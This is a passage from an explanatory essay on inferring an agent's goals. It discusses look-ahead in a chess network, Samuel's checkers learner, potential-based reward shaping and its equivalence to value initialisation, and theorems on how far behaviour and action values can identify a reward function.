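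Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network processes each of the 64 squares separately and passes information between them. The researchers made a small change to a position, such as removing a piece, that altered the network's choice of move. They then copied the activity for one square from the changed position into the network's processing of the original.

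Besides the altered square and the square of the immediate move, one other square had an unusually large effect, the one where a piece would land on White's *next* move (h4 in the example). In one of the later layers, replacing the activity there reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect of any unrelated square averaged 0.55. A simple probe trained on the network's activity also identified White's next move with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends this work and reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

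The network seems to look ahead in at least some difficult positions, although nobody programmed it to. But the policy head learned to imitate the results of searches, and it doesn't calculate a score for winning before it chooses a move. Winning affected its training because the value head and the rules had guided those searches. If we look for the goal in the part that selects the move, we find learned tendencies towards particular moves in particular positions.

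Those tendencies can conflict with winning even when the network has found the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues applied the policy head to the network's intermediate layers to see which move each would have chosen. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the correct move but the final output was a different one. Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate, and 87.3% involved a sacrifice. In 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

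In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head assigned a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the network had chosen. When the researchers altered the network's activity to reduce its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

The policy head's caution is a failure to learn its training target in rare positions, rather than a sign that the network prefers safety to victory, because the search results it was trained to match would have put almost all their weight on the winning move. Safe play is usually a good way to win, and the network applied it where it wasn't. The disagreement between the policy and value heads resembles the one in CoinRun, where the actor ran on past the wall that the critic valued. In the full engine, search can use the value head to correct the policy head's choice, but this check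 is missing when the policy head plays alone.

### Samuel's checkers program

All these programs use the rules of winning in their training or search. A much older checkers program shows what can happen when a program learns without a reward for winning. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described it in 1959 as able to learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

The program chose its moves by minimax and scored positions with a weighted sum of terms, the first of which was the piece advantage. In one version, it used 16 other terms at a time from a list of 38 and adjusted their weights as it played. After each move, it compared the score it had given an earlier position with a new score based on looking ahead from the current one. If the old score was +2 and the new one +5, the earlier evaluation had probably been too pessimistic, so the program gave more weight to terms that had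 raised the old score and less to those that had lowered it. Samuel described this as trying to make the score of the present position resemble the score at the end of the most likely line of play, which is very close to TD learning.

Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their textbook on reinforcement learning, point out that this method included no rewards and no special treatment of the ends of games. It only adjusted evaluations to agree with later ones. If the program gave every position the same score, the earlier and later scores would never differ, so the method would have nothing to correct, and the scores would give no basis for choosing one move over another.

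Samuel conceded in a footnote that the program might keep only terms that have nothing to do with good play, such as a count of the squares on the board. He answered that "the forced inclusion of the piece-advantage term prevents this". The program calculated that term separately and never changed its weight. Sutton and Barto reply that the other weights could still have adjusted to cancel it. Complete cancellation seems unlikely, because it would need a combination of other terms that matched the piece advantage in every position. Partial cancellation would be easier and could still have made a high score a less reliable sign of a win.

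Samuel's paper also shows that winning entered the program in two places outside the learning rule. A player loses at checkers by being unable to move, and the program tested for this separately from the weighted sum. Samuel called inability to move the dominant scoring parameter, and a win that the search could reach outranked any number of pieces.

Game results also helped determine which weights the program kept. In self-play, one player, Alpha, changed its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same ones throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero. Samuel intended this drastic change to free the program from weights that small adjustments could not improve. Sutton and Barto suggest that it may also have freed the program from evaluations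 that were consistent but had little to do with winning. The record of wins still depended partly on judgement, because the program stopped long games and decided which side was ahead.

Consistency is a poor candidate for the program's goal, because the program never chose a move to make its scores agree. Piece advantage is more plausible. It influenced the choice of moves, learning could not alter it, and Samuel described its sign as "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". With the sign reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces, and learning could only make it better at that. Sripada says the same about reward functions. But the program would also have sacrificed pieces for a win it could see, and Samuel regarded piece advantage as an intermediate goal on the way to winning.

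The program's weaknesses suggest that it did not connect the two. In checkers, two kings nearly always beat one. But Samuel explains that when every available move kept the win, a version that remembered positions and their scores could have no basis for choosing the move that made progress. He fixed this by slightly reducing the size of a score for every ply between the present position and the position it came from, which gave the program what he called a sense of direction. A discount factor has the same effect, as does Stockfish's deduction of 0.01 per ply. The version that adjusted its weights usually won quickly once it was ahead, but after 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one when the lone king stayed in a double corner.

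The program is probably best described as pursuing a win where its search could reach one and, everywhere else, piece advantage modified by whatever it had learned. Samuel knew that piece advantage was a means to winning, but nothing in the program represented that relation. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, avoided the difficulty. It also moved its evaluations towards later ones, but it received a reward for winning at the end of the game, so a constant evaluation would have produced an error as soon as a game finished.

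### An aim that appears nowhere in the code

People who work with game programs also attribute aims to them that match no term in the evaluation function. The philosopher Daniel Dennett reported in the 1970s that the designer of one chess program had said of a rival program, "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, but Dennett observed that nothing in the rival program represented such an aim.

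This can happen with Shannon's formula. Suppose both sides have begun by moving the pawn in front of the king two squares forward. If White then moves the queen to h5, White will have 39 possible moves to Black's 26, and the mobility term will be 0.1 × 13 = +1.3. If White instead moves a knight to f3, as most good players would, White will have 27 possible moves to Black's 29, and the term will be −0.2. Everything else in the formula is equal. A program that used these weights and looked one ply ahead would therefore bring its queen out on the second move.

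The program tends to bring its queen out early because each available move is worth 0.1 and the queen has more moves than any other piece. The formula contains no term for bringing out the queen, and the tendency would probably disappear if the program searched far enough ahead to find lines in which the queen is trapped. Dennett's example is therefore good evidence that a goal can be a useful description of behaviour without being a component of the program. It gives less guidance about what the program would do after a change. Since there is no instruction to delete, an engineer who wanted to remove the tendency would have to reduce the weight on mobility, add a penalty for early queen moves or let the program search further.

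## Whether the algorithm itself settles what is reward and what is value

The program that brought its queen out early had an aim that matched no part of its code. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, has a part labelled "reward", but finding that part may not be enough to find the goal if the division between reward and value is flexible. An engineer can move numbers from the reward function to the value function without changing anything the agent does, much as a change of features turned successor weights of (10, 4) into (10, −6).

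### Rewards that cancel out

Engineers often add rewards to guide an agent while it learns. This practice, called shaping, can produce behaviour they didn't intend. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

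Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace such failures to extra rewards that lack a particular form. To get that form, the engineer chooses any function Φ of states, called a potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. Without discounting, these gains and losses sum to zero if the agent returns to the state where it started.

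The proof that this leaves the best policies unchanged takes only a few lines. Over a history that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the extra return is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the episode ends, the final potential is 0 by convention. If it never ends, the factor γⁿ on the final potential shrinks towards 0. Either way the extra return is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The same argument works from any state, so each state's value falls by Φ(s), and so does the value of every action in it.

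Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that an engineer who assumes nothing about the task's rewards or transitions can safely add only rewards equivalent to this form.

Now let Φ be the value function itself. In the food-and-water maze, the potentials are 8.1 for the start, 9 for the left arm, 10 for the food, 3.6 for the right arm and 4 for the water. If the agent collects each state's reward as it leaves that state, the rewards become:

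| Move | Original reward | Extra reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to left arm | 0 | 8.1 − 8.1 = 0 | 0 |
| Left arm to food | 0 | 9 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Food to end | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Start to right arm | 0 | 3.24 − 8.1 = −4.86 | −4.86 |
| Right arm to water | 0 | 3.6 − 3.6 = 0 | 0 |
| Water to end | 4 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 |

The only nonzero reward is now a penalty of 4.86 for turning right at the start, so even food has a reward of 0. The agent still turns left, because 0 exceeds −4.86 by the same amount that 8.1 exceeds 3.24. But anyone who read this reward function as a list of goals would conclude that the agent didn't care about food or water and disliked turning right.

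The shaped reward, r + γV(s′) − V(s), is also the TD error of a learner whose values are exact. If the left arm led to food only seven times in ten, its value would be 6.3. Finding the food would then give a shaped reward of 9 − 6.3 = 2.7, and finding an empty box would give −6.3. An engineer could therefore use an accurate learner's prediction errors as the reward function and keep the same best behaviour. The conflation that Marklund and colleagues studied has no such guarantee, because it adds part of a state's value to the reward without ever subtracting it.

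The trick also works when rewards are attached to states instead of moves. If the potential is 10 at the food, 4 at the water and 0 everywhere else, the shaped rewards are 9 for being in the left arm, 3.6 for being in the right arm and 0 for everything else. The returns are still 8.1 and 3.24. The case against treating values as final ends was that the agent would seem to prize an empty corridor above water. This reward function has exactly that feature, and no choice in the maze counts against it.

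Müller and Kudenko explain that the potential must be 0 whenever an episode ends, even if the engineer stopped it after a fixed number of steps. If the engineer used Φ = V but left a potential of 10 after the agent drank, leaving the water would earn 4 + 9 − 4 = 9. Turning right would then have a return of −4.86 + 0.81 × 9 = 2.43, and the agent would go for the water.

### The same numbers as rewards or as expectations

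In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compares two learners that use Q-learning. This TD method updates action values using the best action value in the next state. The shaped learner starts with action values Q₀(s, a) and receives the extra reward F. The primed learner starts with action values Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no extra reward. Wiewiora proves that the two learners make the same updates if they have the same experiences.

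The proof is by induction. At the beginning, neither learner has changed anything, so the primed learner's action values are higher by Φ(s) in every state s. Suppose this is still true after some number of steps. Both learners now take action a in state s, receive the task's reward r and arrive in s′. The shaped learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and the primed learner's error is

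r + γ max[Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

where "max" picks the best next action, a′. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, it can move outside the maximum, and the two expressions are then identical. With the same learning rate, both learners change Q(s, a) by the same amount, so the gap is still Φ(s) after the update.

The choices also match, because the gap is the same for every action in a state and so doesn't affect any rule that uses only the differences between action values. Such rules include always taking the highest-valued action, taking it except for occasional random choices, and "softmax" rules, which make higher-valued actions more likely.

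In the maze, let Φ be the value function and let the shaped learner's values start at zero. The primed learner's values for both turns then start at 8.1. Suppose each learner first turns right, with a learning rate of 0.5. The shaped learner receives a reward of −4.86 and lowers its value for turning right from 0 to −2.43. The primed learner receives no reward and reaches a state with a discounted value of 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24, below its initial estimate of 8.1. Its error is also −4.86, and its value for turning right falls from 8.1 to 5.67. In both learners, the value for turning left is now 2.43 higher than the value for turning right.

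Revaluation tests can't separate these learners either, because the theorem covers every sequence of experiences. If someone empties the food bowl, the shaped learner receives 0 − 10 = −10 as it leaves, while the primed learner expects 10 and receives nothing, so their errors are again equal.

The shaped and primed learners always act the same way, which is awkward for the idea that learning takes goals as given and corrects beliefs. In the shaped learner, 8.1, 9 and 10 belong to the reward function, which learning never changes, so by that test they count as part of a goal. In the primed learner, the same numbers are first guesses that experience corrects, so they count as part of a belief.

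Müller and Kudenko describe a simpler case. Adding a constant c to every reward has the same effect as using a potential of c/(γ − 1) everywhere. With γ = 0.9, an extra reward of 1 on every step corresponds to a potential of −10. So in a task that never ends, an agent that receives this extra reward behaves just like one that doesn't but starts with every value estimate lower by 10.

Wiewiora extends the equivalence to other TD methods, but Müller and Kudenko point out that it fails if the potential changes during learning, even though the best policies stay the same. It also fails for an agent that responds to the absolute size of its values. For example, if each learner gave up whenever its best action value was below 5, the shaped learner would quit at the start of the maze and the primed learner would carry on.

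### What evidence can reveal about rewards

Shaping is one of several changes to a reward function that can go undetected. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) considers many kinds of evidence and works out, for each kind, which reward functions would produce the same evidence. It assumes unlimited data and an investigator who knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and how the agent turns rewards into choices.

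| What the investigator knows | What remains open about the reward function |
|---|---|
| The action values | How each action's reward is divided among its possible results |
| The choices of a noisily rational agent | The same division, and any potential shaping |
| All the best actions in every state | Everything except which actions are best |
| Preferences between gambles on whole histories | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, the scale, and rewards for moves that can't occur |

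Action values come closest to determining the rewards, but they don't always determine them completely. Suppose again that the left arm leads to food with probability 0.7 and to an empty box otherwise. A designer could add a reward of 3 for reaching the food and −7 for reaching the box. These average to 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0, so no action value changes. Rewards for impossible moves, such as jumping from the start to the water, can also take any value without changing the action values. If rewards can depend only on the state and the action, the action values determine the reward function exactly.

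A noisily rational agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β measures how reliably it picks the better action. With β = 0.5, the maze agent turns left about 92% of the time. An investigator who knows β can use this percentage to calculate the difference of 4.86 between the Q-values of the two turns. But the original and shaped rewards both give 92%, so the investigator can't tell whether the agent is rewarded for food. If the agent never makes a mistake, the investigator can't even calculate the difference, because a penalty of 0.01 or 1,000 for turning right would produce the same behaviour.

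In the result about gambles, the utility of a history is its return. The agent's preferences fix this utility up to scale and an additive constant, but they don't fix how it is divided among the steps. With only one starting state, every potential gives the same preferences. Armstrong's *Utility versus Reward function* reaches a similar conclusion for agents that will make a known, finite number of moves. Utilities and rewards are then interchangeable, but the translation between them isn't unique, because one can add a reward at one step and subtract it at another.

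The translation from utility to reward can fail when there is no final move. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if it makes the same move forever and 0 otherwise. Armstrong's method sets the reward for each step to the change in expected utility under some fixed policy. If that policy is certain to make a different move eventually, the expected utility is always 0, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to keep repeating the move.

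Skalse and colleagues show that noisy choices between clips of behaviour determine the reward for every possible move if the person judges each clip only by its rewards, because the investigator can then compare a single move with an empty clip. But Marklund and Van Roy questioned this assumption. If people also count the value they expect after a clip ends, their choices may again fail to reveal shaping. Without discounting, shaping raises the reward within a clip by Φ(end) − Φ(start) and lowers the value expected afterwards by Φ(end). The total changes by −Φ(start), which is the same for any two clips with the same starting state.

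The cancellation in the shaping proof also depends on discounting by the same factor at every step. People often seem to discount hyperbolically instead, giving a reward t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + t). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. Beforehand, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

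Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of agents with non-exponential discounting generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the best policy. Reward functions that fit the same behaviour equally well can therefore lead to different advice about what the agent should do.

### When the agent may be irrational

The gym member's behaviour makes sense only to someone who knows how they discount. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an investigator who doesn't know how an agent gets from rewards to actions. They describe the agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns reward functions into policies and includes all the agent's skill, biases and oversights. The investigator knows the agent's policy π in every situation and needs to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

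Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. An agent that always turns left in the maze might therefore want water above all and be very bad at getting it.

Nobody would take such a planner seriously, and an obvious remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

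- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else

Anyone with a correct explanation of the agent can run its planner on its reward function to get π, then turn π into one of these pairs with a few more lines of code. So in any reasonable programming language, a degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the shortest correct explanation. For a chess engine, the greedy pair would give a reward of 1 to whatever move the engine makes, so its "reward function" would contain the whole engine.

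Every sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the rewards are negated and the planner seeks the lowest possible return. If food has a reward of −10 and water −4, such a planner turns left. So we can't use simplicity to tell whether the agent is good at getting what it wants or equally good at avoiding it. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, and neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function.

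Armstrong and Mindermann argue more tentatively that the explanation people would accept is longer than the degenerate ones, because it must specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation would have to include that difference.

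Even so, people often agree about what someone wants and whether that person is acting foolishly. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't solve the problem, because π already covers every situation. But the theorem assumes that the investigator sees only the agent's behaviour, so one who can look inside the agent may have more evidence.

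### Reading the program

The shaped and primed learners are easy to tell apart in code. The shaped learner computes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at every step and adds it to the reward, while the primed learner writes Φ into a table once, before learning begins, and then overwrites it. Resetting both tables to zero halfway through training would confirm the difference, because the shaped learner would still receive −4.86 whenever it turned right, but the primed learner would lose its head start. Similarly, a program that stores a reward of 10 for food and searches for the highest return contains no step that minimises anything, so its mirror image describes its behaviour but not its workings.

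Armstrong and Mindermann accept that looking inside an agent's algorithm can help show what the agent wants. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and her hand loses only if he has one particular pair of cards. She calls, which wins the hand if hers is better and loses money if it isn't. She might want the money and expect to win because Bob is so unlikely to have that pair. Or she might want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he looks so confident. In the first case, her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the second, it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both algorithms lead her to call, but they suggest opposite goals.

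Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* chooses between descriptions of a brain more systematically, by judging them on causal fit, compression and charity. These criteria exclude some of the degenerate pairs. Charity counts against the mirror image, because someone who seeks the lowest return by their own preferences is as irrational as possible. Causal fit counts against a planner that ignores rewards if the brain computes something like expected reward.

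Armstrong's work raises difficulties for all three criteria. Compression is a form of the preference for simplicity that he and Mindermann found insufficient. Charity can favour the greedy pair, since an agent that wants only to do exactly what it does will never make a mistake. We must therefore rely mainly on the causal criterion, but the greedy pair can fit a model-free agent's causal structure surprisingly well. At the start of the maze, the agent looks up 8.1 and 3.24 and takes the action with the larger number. A greedy planner with immediate rewards of 8.1 and 3.24 would perform the same steps in the same order.

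These two descriptions can be distinguished because learning corrects the 8.1. Ku's scheme can take this into account, because it considers how a brain would respond to all possible inputs. But the shaped and primed learners respond identically to all inputs while they are learning, so they can be distinguished only by their causal details. If a brain worked like the shaped learner, the causal criterion would favour the description with extra rewards. Compression might favour the description with higher starting values, which Wiewiora recommends as simpler. Ku would then need a rule for weighing the two criteria.

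An engineer or an automatic optimiser could also rewrite the program without changing what it does, by replacing the original rewards and potentials with a single table of shaped rewards. The new program would store a reward of 0 for food, with no record that it had ever been 10. Someone who relied on the stored reward term would get a different answer after the rewrite.

A label is weak evidence of what a variable represents. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that Alice's code reveals her goal only if names such as "probability of winning" mean what they appear to mean. Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* considers a part of her algorithm whose output depends on how confident Bob seems. The output might measure the strength of Bob's hand. But if Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer, the same output could mean that his hand is weak, and an algorithm that seemed to be trying to win would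 actually be trying to lose. Armstrong suggests checking how the part learns. If its output moves in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, it is probably an estimate of his hand.

Correction by evidence is not always necessary. In another of Armstrong's examples, Alice has to guess which word Bob is hinting at. She relies on a map of how closely he associates different words, but the map is wrong and gets worse with every round. On its own, it could equally be interpreted as an accurate map of which words to avoid. But if it belongs to a larger model of Bob that Alice uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, it makes more sense to say that she is trying to understand him and failing. A part's role therefore depends on its connections to other parts as well as its learning rule.

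In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes applying this approach to people by finding their mental models and which outcomes in those models they label "better" or "worse". He argues that this avoids the impossibility theorem because two algorithms with the same policy can contain different models and labels. A commenter replied that someone must still decide which models and labels belong to the person. For example, a person imagining a friend's situation may simulate the friend's preferences, which are not their own. Llama's TD errors raised the same problem, since they tracked the rewards in someone else's choices.

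The code is still relevant despite the commenter's objection. The shaped learner's −4.86 survives a reset and the primed learner's 8.1 does not, whatever the engineers call the numbers. But we need a further assumption, of the kind Armstrong calls normative, to conclude from this that one number is a goal and the other a belief.

### Changing the maze

Another approach is to change the environment and compare the behavior each reward function produces. Suppose someone swaps the exits of the two arms, so that the left arm leads to water and the right arm to food, and the agent has time to learn the new layout. The potentials stay the same.

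If the shaped reward is a rule about moves, the agent recomputes it for the moves that are now possible. Going from the start to the right arm still gives a reward of −4.86. Going from the right arm to the food now gives 0.9 × 10 − 3.6 = 5.4, which is discounted to 4.86 at the start, so turning right has a return of 0. Going from the start to the left arm gives 0, and going from the left arm to the water gives 0.9 × 4 − 9 = −5.4, so turning left has a return of −4.86. The agent therefore turns right and reaches the food.

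If an engineer had stored the same shaped rewards as a table of states and actions, it would have made no difference in the old maze, because each action had only one result. In the new maze, the table still has −4.86 for turning right at the start and 0 for everything else, so the agent turns left and reaches the water. The version with rewards of 9 and 3.6 for being in the arms fails in the same way.

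| Reward function | Return for left, old maze | Return for right, old maze | Return for left, new maze | Return for right, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards for food and water | 8.1 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 8.1 |
| Shaped rewards as a rule about moves | 0 | −4.86 | −4.86 | 0 |
| Shaped rewards as a table of states and actions | 0 | −4.86 | 0 | −4.86 |
| Rewards for being in the arms | 8.1 | 3.24 | 8.1 | 3.24 |

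The swap therefore reveals a difference between reward functions that were equivalent in the old maze. Two favour food wherever it is, and the other two favour a route. This supports the idea that a goal should pick out the same outcomes even when the world's workings change. It also shows that an agent can reliably pursue food even if its reward for food is 0.

An investigator can't replace this test with more data from the old maze. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's results have different probabilities in a new environment, the old action values are consistent with any average reward for that action there. For example, going from the left arm to the water was impossible before the swap, so a reward of 1,000 for that move would have been consistent with every action value. A policy gives no more information, because it can be computed from action values. The theorem assumes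 that rewards can depend on the next state. If they couldn't, such rewards would be ruled out, but a policy would still be compatible with the shaped table that leads to the water.

Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments, which would gradually rule out rewards that depend on a particular layout. Some ambiguities would remain however many mazes were used. The shaping proof does not depend on the transition probabilities, so a rule about moves matches the original rewards in every layout with the same discount factor. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number does not change the behaviour of an agent that always takes the best action. The mirror image, with negative rewards and a planner that minimises, also predicts the turn to the right after the swap. Only an assumption about rationality, or inspecting the planner's workings, would exclude it.

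The ambiguity between original and shaped rewards doesn't affect predictions of what the agent will do, but it does affect judgments of how well things are going for the agent. Under the original rewards, an agent that starts an episode beside the food gets 10 and one that starts beside the water gets 4. Under the shaped rewards, both get 0. The agent never chooses where to start, so its choices in these mazes wouldn't show whether it would rather have started beside the food.
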